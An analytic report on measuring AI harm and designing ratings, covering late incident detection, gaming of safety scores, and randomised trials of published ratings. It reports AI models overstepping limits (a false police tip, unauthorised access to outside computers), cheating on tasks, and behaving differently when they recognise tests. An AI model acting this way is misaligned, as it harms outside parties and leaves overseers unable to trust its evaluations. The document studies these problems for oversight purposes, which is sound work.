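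On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. A list of July's incidents compiled in September would have missed it.

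Another incident took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company had scanned about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computers. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff found records that the scan had missed, including those of an incident from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely. It found no other case as severe.

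The victims couldn't have filled the gap. In July, before the January incident came to light, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported that two of the three affected companies had not noticed.

Late detection can create a false improvement. Suppose that a developer has ten incidents every quarter. It discovers five in the same quarter, three in the next and two in the one after that. At the end of the year, its record will look like this:

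| Quarter | Actual incidents | Incidents known at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 10 | 10 |
| April–June | 10 | 10 |
| July–September | 10 | 8 |
| October–December | 10 | 5 |

A rater that published its first scores in July could claim that incidents had halved. To avoid this, researchers should record when each incident happened and when someone discovered it, and wait equally long after each quarter before counting its incidents. The January incident suggests that six months may not be enough.

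A thorough search for incidents can make a developer look less safe. Anthropic might never have found one incident now in its records if it hadn't prepared data for METR. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the outside assessment would appear to have made the company less safe. Developers that search 481 million records shouldn't be penalised for finding more incidents than developers that search none, so the harm record needs some measure of how thoroughly each developer searched.

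People may also disagree about whether an incident happened as reported. Curi and Isenstadt (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*, described an unauthorised action that Anthropic had disclosed. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) reported that Georgia officials disputed this account and said the information was available on a free public website. A harm record should keep such cases in a separate category until someone establishes what happened. Otherwise, a test's result could depend on which news story the researcher read.

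### From safety tests to real incidents

Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents happened while it was testing models without the cyber safeguards its released products have. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models included Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The incidents had real victims, so they belong in a record of the developer's conduct, but they are poor evidence about the products customers use, which have safeguards and run in different conditions.

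The same gap makes safety scores hard to interpret. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* (hugobowne) summarises results from Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, the model acted destructively in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers had written the beginning of each model's response, which can push a model towards bad behaviour that it would seldom start by itself. Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos Preview bypassed restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses.

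These figures measure different behaviours, so they can't be used to calculate how much a test exaggerates the risk. They do show why a 20% failure rate in a difficult test doesn't imply a 20% failure rate in use. Such a test could still be useful if models that do worse on it also cause more incidents, but checking this requires results from more than one model.

No widely known study has compared many deployed AI systems' test scores with their later incidents, as an AI version of the Marsh McLennan study would. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends using test scores to set premiums, as a partial substitute for claims data, but the recommendation doesn't establish how accurate those premiums would be.

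Providers could run a smaller study with data they already have, comparing each model version's test score with its rate of harmful actions in ordinary use. They would have to account for changes in what customers ask each version to do. If people trust a newer model with harder tasks, its incident rate may rise even though it handles every task more safely.

### Frequent small harms and rare catastrophes

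A successful study of this kind would still apply only to the harms it counted. Suppose one agent causes 1,000 wrong refunds of $100 a year, while another has a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of causing $1 billion in damage. Both have an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Researchers could compare the first agent's score with 1,000 losses, but the second agent will almost certainly cause no damage during the study, whether or not its score is accurate.

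Even with 1,000 agents like the second one, researchers should expect only about one catastrophe in ten years, and a single event can't show whether low-rated systems are generally more dangerous. The systems would also have changed greatly in that time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, it would double about 30 times in ten years.

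So many businesses rely on the same three providers that a fault in one model could lead to thousands of insurance claims on the same day. Because these claims would all come from one fault, treating each as a separate test of the rating would make the result look far more certain than it is.

Small harms could be measured in place of large ones if they had the same causes. This is plausible in driving, where a driver who often brakes hard may be following too closely, which could also cause a crash. But an AI system may give the wrong voting deadline because its information is out of date, and that error is little help in predicting whether the system could break into a power company. A more capable model might make fewer everyday errors but be able to do more damage when it fails. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a pattern like this, in which published measures of accuracy and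 alignment improve while the worst incidents become more severe.

For catastrophic risks, a rater has to rely on other evidence, such as tests of dangerous abilities, near misses and checks of whether safeguards can stop a determined attacker. This evidence can justify precautions even though it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. A rater that covers both everyday errors and catastrophes should therefore publish two scores and say which it has tested against actual harm.

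## Detecting and limiting gaming

Once a rating affects sales or insurance premiums, companies have a reason to raise their scores as cheaply as possible. A company is gaming the rating if its score rises but the harm the score should indicate does not fall. It can do this by fixing only what the rating measures, changing what the rater can see, behaving differently during tests or influencing the rater. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example when an engineer works through a list of failed checks without asking whether the repairs make customers safer.

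### Fixing only what the rating measures

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, introduced a crash test in which only the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of which earned the highest rating, "good".

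IIHS ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings to find out whether passengers had benefited too. Only one did well enough for a good rating. Three were acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and its door opened. Inspecting the cars would have missed some of these differences. The Subaru Forester looked the same on both sides with its bumper cover off, but its passenger side was only marginal.

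IIHS was partly responsible, because it had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. The rating misled only people who thought it described the whole car. Drivers did benefit, and IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that those in good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than those in poor-rated ones.

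An older IIHS test, in which 40% of the car's front strikes a barrier, didn't have this problem. IIHS ran it on the passenger side of two of the SUVs and found little difference from the driver side. Its engineer Becky Mueller explained that countries with right-hand-drive cars run that test on the other side, so a manufacturer selling worldwide has to strengthen both.

The equivalent in AI is training a model towards known test questions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In a controlled experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena measures which answers people prefer, not safety, and some of the gain may have been useful to ordinary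 users. A rater can check whether a gain is limited to familiar kinds of questions by also testing the model on questions from an unrelated source.

### Changing what the rater can see

A security rating depends on the rater's list of the company's machines. Automated matching makes mistakes, so companies need a way to dispute that list, but they have little reason to point out mistakes that help them. Suppose a rater lists 20 neglected machines that don't belong to a company and misses 20 neglected machines that do. The errors cancel out, so the score is about right. If the company disputes only the machines that aren't its own, the correction is accurate but the score becomes too high.

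No published study appears to show how often companies get faulty servers removed from a rater's list without taking them offline, which doesn't lower the companies' risk. A shorter list isn't always a sign of gaming, because a company may have lowered its risk by taking a faulty server offline.

An AI company could similarly remove riskier functions from the free version of its product, which outsiders can test, and leave them in the paid version. The rater may also receive a different version from the one customers use. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that the model it ranked was the one available to the public. Companies have legitimate reasons to test unfinished versions, but the resulting scores may describe versions that customers cannot get.

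Ratings that deduct points for past incidents reward companies for recording fewer of them. A company could discourage staff from reporting failures or adopt a narrower definition of an incident. This would be especially hard to detect because the score and the harm record would improve together.

### Behaving differently when tested

Volkswagen is the best-known example of gaming a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that its diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them.

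An AI model may behave differently in tests even if nobody designed it to. To do so, it has to recognise the test and then act on that recognition. The evidence that models recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence that they act on it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations came from tests or from real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 76% to 89%, and at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did better than the company's older ones. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from barely recognising tests to nearly matching American models in a few months.

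Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found an even larger difference at OpenAI. In each of six groups of tests, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the records as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to rely on obvious features such as exam-style questions. Two of the six groups were private, so keeping test questions secret did not make them look like real use.

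These studies asked the models directly, which shows what they can recognise rather than what they notice unprompted. Another method is to count how often a model mentions being tested while it works. According to Forkast, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than other recent models, while internal signs of recognition remained common. Apollo still saw so many mentions in its preliminary tests that it declined to give a formal assessment of the model.

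The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests, so a rating based on those tests would have understated their safety. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

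peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a small experiment with a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This is tentative evidence from one task. It also doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added sentence indicated what the test measured as well as the fact that it was a test.

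*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), however, found only a loose link between recognising a test and behaving differently in open models, though it examined the change in behaviour closely in just one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's records, an AI judge linked internal signs of test recognition to a choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. To correct a score, a rater would need to know whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, and by how much. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of either.

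### Influencing the rater

Credit ratings provide an unusually clean test of whether a rater's judgments depend on who pays it. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, four years after Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and the difference disappeared once issuers paid. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in bonds can't explain the change.

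S&P's average rating rose by about a fifth of a rating category. That lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, a saving of $51,000 a year in 1974. The increase occurred only among bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

However, higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better and quicker at predicting default, and interpreted the higher ratings as more informative. S&P's ratings could have become both higher and more accurate if they had previously been too harsh. So comparing ratings with defaults is a better test of bias than comparing different agencies' ratings.

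Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's policies let selected companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions are scored with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will average about 20 points above the versions' true level. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so its choice may have reflected real improvement as well as luck.

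Google also received an estimated 19% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, received a combined 30%. Training on this data can raise a model's position, so unequal access affects the ranking. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

### How gaming shows in the data

The clearest warning sign of gaming is a score that improves while harm stays the same. This happened when truck drivers followed driving-hour rules more closely but did not have fewer crashes. To judge whether harm has changed, the rater has to account for changes in the system's use and for late reports.

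Gaming can also make results differ between announced and unannounced tests. The passenger-side crash tests were effectively unannounced, since manufacturers had designed their cars for a driver-side test. An AI rater could randomly choose which tests to announce, so that any systematic difference would come from the announcement. A few hundred tests would be enough to detect a gap as large as Fable 5.2's, but distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 12% one would take about 3,800 tests in each group.

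Scores may bunch just above a grade boundary. Suppose about 50 companies normally receive each rating from 680 to 720, in steps of ten, and an insurer then begins to require a 700. If 20 companies now have a 690 and 80 have a 700, about 30 have probably raised their scores to 700. They may have made real repairs to get there, so bunching alone doesn't prove gaming. Their later incidents would help show whether the repairs were real, but at the 2.35% annual rate in Marsh McLennan's insurance data, 80 companies would have only about two incidents a year, so the rater would have to combine data from several years or boundaries.

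A signal may also lose its power to predict harm after the rater publishes it. In an invented example, 1,000 customer-service agents answer a fixed set of questions about refunds. Before publication, 800 fail and 200 pass. In the following year, 12% of those that fail and 4% of those that pass cause a loss, so the relative risk is 3.

The rater then publishes the questions. The companies behind 600 failing agents correct the answers to those questions and change nothing else. The rater tests every agent again and counts the next year's losses:

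| | Losses among agents that fail | Losses among agents that pass | Relative risk | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 96 of 800 (12%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 3.0 | 104 |
| After publication, only the tested answers improve | 24 of 200 (12%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 1.2 | 104 |
| After publication, if the 600 agents had become safer | 24 of 200 (12%) | 32 of 800 (4%) | 3.0 | 56 |

The share of agents that pass has risen from 20% to 80%, but the number of losses hasn't changed. The 600 altered agents are as risky as before and now make up most of the group that passes. If they had become as safe as the original 200, total losses would have fallen to 56 and the relative risk would still be 3.

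An insurer that uses the test to set prices could lose money as a result. If each loss costs $100,000 and the insurer continues to charge the 800 passing agents for a 4% risk, it will collect $3.2 million and pay out $8 million.

Even 1,000 agents provide only moderately strong evidence that the signal has weakened. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk is roughly 1.5 to 6.1 before publication and 0.8 to 1.8 afterwards. A signal can also weaken because the threats change, as may have happened with botnet infections in security ratings. The rater can better distinguish gaming from changing threats by keeping a second, similar set of questions secret. If the secret set still has a relative risk near 3 while the published set falls to 1.2, gaming is the more likely cause.

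### What the remedies cost

Keeping the questions hidden stops companies from preparing for specific ones, and rotating them limits the damage from a leak. But if the questions change every month, a higher score may only mean that the new ones are easier. The rater can ask both the old and new sets in one round to measure the difference in difficulty, which roughly doubles the cost of that round.

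A rater can also widen the test. According to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*, IIHS required an acceptable or good passenger-side result for its top award from the 2018 model year. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that the first 13 midsize cars did quite well. The earlier study tested SUVs, so these results don't measure how much any model improved. Manufacturers also had more than a year's warning that IIHS might rate the passenger side. That warning may have made the test less useful as a surprise, but it gave them time to strengthen their cars, which was the purpose.

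Testing through ordinary user accounts makes it harder for a provider to give the rater a special version of the system. The rater has to pay for subscriptions and may need the provider's permission for automated testing. The provider could give that permission in advance without learning which accounts the rater uses. The rater can't use this method to test an agent that works only inside a bank, and the model may still distinguish artificial questions from real ones.

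Tests built from real conversations are harder for models to recognise. Williams and colleagues took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a model write a new reply to each. When GPT-5.2 did this with its own past conversations, it classified 5.1% of the resulting records as tests, almost the same share as for real use. Outside raters don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat of how often models misbehaved were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

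That is useful for finding problems but too imprecise for fine grades. Even with private data, the researchers underestimated one fault by a factor of 21. Developers can also train on any public collection, so an outside rater would need to keep gathering new conversations, with users' consent. Li and colleagues recommend publishing how easily models recognise a test alongside its results. Readers would then know to put less weight on easily recognised tests, although the scores themselves would not be corrected.

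To prevent selective publication, Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Companies might then test fewer early versions and miss faults they could have fixed before release. For safety ratings, a compromise would be to allow private practice tests but base the public score on new questions.

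If users of the rating paid for it, the rated company would no longer have influence as a customer, but other conflicts would arise. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research suggesting that ratings can favour the preferences of the investors who pay for them, although scrutiny from a company's other investors can limit the bias. An insurer that paid for AI ratings might welcome low scores that justified higher premiums.

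Charging users for ratings may also bring in too little money. *Who should pay for ESG ratings?* presents a theoretical model of ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, in which investors can learn about a rating from its effect on the share price without buying it. This limits what the rater can earn. Buyers of AI products could likewise infer ratings without paying, by seeing which vendors insurers accept. If insurers and corporate buyers shared the fee, the rater would depend less on either, provided no payer could withdraw its money over an unwelcome score.

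Recalibration means regularly comparing each signal with later harm and giving less weight to signals that no longer predict it. It works against any kind of gaming, as long as the harm record is reliable. The main drawback is delay, because the rater has to wait for losses to happen and for companies to report them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that models based on past losses will lag behind AI systems that change quickly. Recalibration should therefore supplement hidden tests, which can reveal a problem before anyone loses money.

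The same paper recommends an anonymous incident database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. It would encourage staff to report failures that their employer would rather not record. A trusted body would have to hold the names to match those reports to companies' scores, and staff would have to believe that it would keep their identities secret.

### Secrecy and the right to appeal

A company can lose customers or insurance because of a wrong score, so it needs a way to contest the evidence. *Principles for fair and accurate security ratings* (Voci, 2022) sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's rules for this. Rated organisations should be able to see their rating and the data that changed it, submit corrections and appeal, whether or not they are customers of the rater. The rater should mark ratings as disputed until it resolves the dispute, correct errors promptly and give reasonable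 notice before changing its method. It should also validate its method and keep commercial agreements from directly affecting scores. Supporters include the raters Bitsight and SecurityScorecard, and large companies they may rate, such as JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft.

These rules suit security ratings better than AI tests. A company can check whether an internet address belongs to it without learning how to manipulate the rating. But if a company's AI system fails 20 of 200 hidden questions and the rater shows the company all 20, the company has seen a tenth of the test. Advance notice of new questions would also let companies prepare for them.

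The best compromise is for the rater to tell the company the general kind of failure immediately and let an independent reviewer examine the disputed questions and answers. The reviewer could check whether the rater tested the right product, marked the answers correctly and repeated the test often enough. If the company still objects, the rater could show it the failed questions and replace them with new ones of similar difficulty. Each appeal would then use up staff time and test questions. A small filing fee, refunded after a successful appeal, would discourage companies from appealing just to see the questions.

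Under the Chamber's principles, raters should also not publicise individual organisations' ratings. This protects companies from unfair damage, but it would rule out the public reports that led the heaviest spam senders to improve when private reports did not. A rater that wants to use public pressure could instead hold back a new score for a short, fixed period while the company checks the evidence. After that, the rater should publish the score even if an appeal is still open, and mark it as disputed. Otherwise, a company could keep a bad score hidden by continuing to appeal.

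## Designing a trial of AI ratings

Harm can fall in three ways after a rating appears. Safer companies may opt in to being rated, which lowers harm among rated systems but not total harm. Rated companies may make their systems safer. Customers may move to better-rated systems, which can lower total harm even if no system improves.

Selection, improvement and customer movement each need a separate comparison. Researchers can measure selection by comparing the past losses of companies that join with those of companies that decline, before the rater has scored any of them. They can measure improvement by publishing scores for randomly chosen systems and comparing harm per task between those systems and the rest. They can measure customer movement by showing the scores to a random half of buyers, for example on an online marketplace for AI agents. If companies improve their systems, both groups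 of buyers benefit, so any difference in harm between the groups comes from the buyers' choices.

Suppose refund agents A and B each handle 500,000 requests a year. A gets 1% wrong and B gets 3% wrong, for a total of 20,000 errors. After the rater publishes their scores, B's error rate falls to 2.5% and 200,000 requests move from B to A, so the total falls to 14,500. B's improvement would have prevented 2,500 errors if no requests had moved, and the movement prevented the other 3,000. In practice, the requests that move may be harder than A's usual ones, which would raise A's error rate even though A had not become worse.

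### Publishing a random half of the scores

The best single design is to score every system privately and then publish the scores of a random half. A rater could list 2,280 customer-service agents that issue refunds, test them all in the same way and choose 1,140 at random. It would publish the scores of that half and update them regularly. It would keep testing the others but tell nobody their scores, not even the companies that run them. After a year, researchers would count the systems in each half that had caused a serious loss.

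Companies can't respond to scores they haven't seen, so the unpublished half tests how well the score predicts harm when nobody acts on it. Only chance decided which scores the rater published, so the difference between the halves gives the effect of publication. Invented results might look like this:

| Systems with a serious loss | Worse-scoring systems | Better-scoring systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
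| Scores unpublished | 34 of 570 (6%) | 11 of 570 (2%) | 45 of 1,140 (4%) |
| Scores published | 12 of 570 (2%) | 11 of 570 (2%) | 23 of 1,140 (2%) |

Here the score predicts harm, with a relative risk of 3 in the unpublished half, and publishing the score halves the number of systems with a loss. As in the earlier chatbot example, the score would look useless if we had data only from the published half.

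If customers leave a badly rated agent for one whose rating is unpublished, the second agent will handle more requests and probably cause more losses, which exaggerates the benefit of publishing ratings. Researchers should therefore also compare losses per thousand requests.

The result would apply mainly to the kind of system in the trial. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a 2026 paper on how to justify claims about AI systems, argues that a successful trial supports a claim only about a particular intervention, outcome and setting. For example, a rating that reduced losses from refund agents might not reduce losses from coding agents.

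The closest precedent is a trial of hospital report cards in Ontario. *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care* (Tu, Donovan and colleagues, 2009) scored hospital organisations on their treatment of heart attacks and heart failure, including whether heart-attack patients got aspirin within six hours. It randomly assigned 44 organisations to have their report cards published in January 2004 and 42 to have theirs published in September 2005. In the year after the first publication, the early group did not improve significantly more on either overall score. The difference was 1.5 percentage points for heart attacks (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 5.1) and 0.6 for heart failure (−4.5 to 5.7). But the share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days was 2.5 points lower in the early group (0.1 to 4.9).

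The lower death rate could be due to chance, since it only just reached statistical significance and was one of many secondary outcomes. If it was real, a trial that measured only the scores would have missed the main benefit. Tu and colleagues suggest that hospitals made different local changes, which together could have saved lives without greatly improving the average on most measures.

Their report cards came out only once and described care from about three to five years earlier. The researchers think more frequent and timely reports might have worked better. A continuous AI rating could provide such reports.

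A trial needs a third group of companies that learn their scores privately if it is to separate the effect of awareness from that of public pressure, as the American spam trial did. *Clearing the Air* (AEA RCT Registry, 2017) describes such a plan for rating industrial plants in Maharashtra, India, on their air pollution. In the first phase, 79 plants would receive public ratings, 40 private ratings and 79 no ratings. *Increasing the Transparency of Environmental Regulation in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, describes a larger sample of 700 plants and lists the results as forthcoming.

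Private scores have a poor record in the studies that tested them without publishing them. McGill University reports that confidential report cards did not improve heart-attack care in a randomised trial of hospitals, and private reports also failed to reduce spam. An AI trial with a limited budget should therefore leave out the third group, which would receive only private scores, because including it would increase the number of systems by half.

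As in the spam trial, publicity can also change companies in the comparison group, which makes its effect look smaller. Several of the Ontario hospitals in the delayed group started improvements after hearing about the first report cards. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found a much larger effect of this kind when the US workplace-safety regulator issued press releases about violations. The regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance at other workplaces as much as one press release did. The American Economic Association's summary of the paper reports 73% fewer violations at other companies nearby.

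To reduce this problem, the rater could publish every score in some randomly chosen industries and none in the others. Companies usually pay more attention to their own industry, so the published scores would have less effect on companies in the other group. The trial would need more companies, because those in the same industry tend to resemble each other.

### Alternatives to keeping half the scores secret

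**Staggered introduction** suits a rater that plans to publish scores for every company but can't start with all of them at once. The rater randomises the order in which companies join, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. EPIC India's *Information Disclosure to Improve Environmental Regulation* describes this design in the Maharashtra scheme, where the control plants were due to receive public ratings after the evaluation.

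As in a difference-in-differences analysis, researchers must compare rated and not-yet-rated companies over the same period, since AI systems may improve for reasons other than the ratings. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) recommends relying mainly on data from the period when some groups have started the intervention and others have not. The design provides little evidence about long-term effects because the comparison ends once every company is rated.

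**Randomly offered discounts** suit ratings that need a company's permission, such as those that use its internal records. An insurer offers a random half of its customers a discount for joining, and lets the others join without one. This is called an encouragement design because the researchers randomise the encouragement rather than participation.

Suppose that 60% of companies with the offer join, compared with 20% of the others. Over the next year, 1.8% of all the companies with the offer suffer a loss, including those that turned it down, compared with 2.0% of the others. For every 10,000 companies in each group, the offer brings in 4,000 extra participants and prevents 20 losses. The effect among companies that joined because of the discount is:

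(1.8% − 2.0%) / (60% − 20%) = −0.5 percentage points

This doesn't show how the rating affected the 20% that would have joined anyway, or how it would affect the 40% that refused even with a discount.

The random offer is an instrumental variable, so it must increase take-up and affect losses only through take-up. *Developing a Digital Marketplace for Family Planning*, a report on a health trial with this design, explains these two conditions. An offer letter that described common refund frauds would break the second condition, because companies might fix their agents without joining. *Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials* adds that one participant's assignment must not affect another's outcome. The discount must also not deter any company that would have joined without it.

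The same trial can measure selection, meaning how those who choose to take part differ from those who decline. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019) randomly chose 3,300 of 4,834 university employees for a voluntary health programme with rewards of up to $650. The other 1,534 couldn't join. In the year before the programme, those who later took part had medical costs $1,384 lower than those who declined. Comparing participants with non-participants suggested that the programme saved money. The randomised comparison found no significant saving, and its 99% confidence interval excluded the saving suggested by the simple comparison.

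**Ending monitoring for a random group** is possible when many companies already take part. The insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied ended monitoring for every participant after one period, so the researchers had to compare participants with unmonitored drivers. An AI insurer could instead stop monitoring a random half of its participants and tell them so. Both halves would have volunteered, so a later difference in losses could not come from selection. To isolate the effect of monitoring, the insurer would need to give both halves the same discount. As in the driving study, if participants kept habits they had formed under monitoring, the trial would understate the original benefit. Researchers would also need loss data that continued after monitoring stopped.

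**Comparing systems on either side of a grade boundary** requires no new experiment. If 700 is the lowest score for a B, a system with 699 is probably about as safe as one with 701, but only the second gets a B. Johnson used a similar boundary. The workplace regulator generally issued press releases only for penalties above about $40,000. In slides on the research, Johnson (2022) describes random assignment of press releases as the ideal experiment and the boundary as a substitute.

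For AI ratings, comparing systems just above and below a grade boundary would measure the effect of getting a B instead of a C, rather than the effect of being rated. *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology* notes that when the boundary doesn't fully determine who gets the treatment, the estimate applies only to those whose treatment depends on which side they fall. The method also fails if companies can push their scores just over the line. Because it uses only systems near the boundary, it needs a large sample. If a tenth of systems are close enough, a comparison that needs 1,140 on each side requires about 22,800 in total.

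### How many systems a trial needs

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two percentages:

n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of systems in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares involved in harm without and with publication. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none (the significance level, α) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power, 1 − β). These choices give z values of 1.96 and 0.84, and the squared term is about 7.85.

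If publication halves the harm rate from 4% to 2%, detecting the effect takes 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 systems per group. Detecting a 30% cut, from 2% to 1.4%, takes about 7,300 per group. The second trial needs over six times as many systems because the difference is 0.6 percentage points instead of 2.

Testing whether scores predict harm can take fewer systems than testing whether publishing them reduces it. Detecting the difference between harm rates of 6% and 2% in the invented results takes about 370 systems in each score band, and the unpublished half of the trial has 570 in each. A trial large enough to detect a halving of harm could therefore also detect a difference this large between score bands.

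The discount design needs far more companies because the offer changes the behaviour of only 40% of them. This reduces a half-percentage-point effect to a difference of 0.2 points, between 2.0% and 1.8%, which would take about 73,000 companies per group to detect. If every company in one group joined and none in the other did, detecting the full half-point effect would take about 10,800 per group.

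### Why a handful of developers is not enough

The formula assumes that the systems' outcomes are independent, which is not true of systems that share a model. Fifty refund agents built on one model therefore provide less information than fifty built on different models. Naqvi and colleagues describe ignoring this kind of grouping as a particularly common error in their field.

Researchers measure the similarity with an intracluster correlation, which is 0 if systems on the same model are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all have the same outcome. If a trial puts every system that uses a given model in the same group, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

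Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With m = 50 systems per model and a correlation of ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The correlation for AI losses is unknown, and the factor depends heavily on it. At 0.01 the factor would be about 1.5, and at 0.10 it would be 5.9.

Adding more systems per model can't make up for too few models. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, show that the number of clusters in each group, which here means models, must exceed the ordinary sample size multiplied by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.05, the requirements are:

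| Harm without and with publication | Systems per group if independent | Systems per group with 50 per model | Minimum models per group, with any number of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 | 3,900 | 57 |
| 2% and 1.4% | 7,300 | 25,100 | 365 |

By the same rule, a trial would need about ten models per group even if publication eliminated a 4% harm rate. The Future of Life Institute's latest index covers only nine companies. A trial that published scores for some leading developers and not others would therefore be too small to show whether publication reduced this kind of harm.

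A trial of deployers is more realistic. Researchers can publish scores for a random half of the businesses that use each model, so both halves contain the same models. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) shows that grouping then slightly increases a trial's power, because faults in a shared model affect both halves and largely cancel out. The paper's formula is for continuous outcomes, but as a rough guide it would reduce the 1,140 systems needed per group to about 1,080. However, if a developer responds to the scores by fixing its model, both halves benefit, so the trial would measure only the effect of what deployers did.

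To study leading developers, a rater could randomise faults instead of companies. It could report several hundred faults to the developers privately, then publicly list a random half by type and severity, without instructions for exploiting them. If developers normally repair 40% of privately reported faults within three months, detecting a rise to 50% would take about 385 faults per group. Faults with the same cause would have to go in the same group, since one repair might fix them all. This trial would show whether publicity changes developers' practice, but not whether it reduces harm.

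### Near misses and changes in reporting

A trial can be smaller if it counts near misses, such as a wrong refund that a spending limit or an employee blocks. If 20% of systems have a near miss in a year and publishing the ratings cuts that by 30%, to 14%, detecting the change takes about 610 systems per group. Detecting the same proportional cut from 2% takes 7,300 per group.

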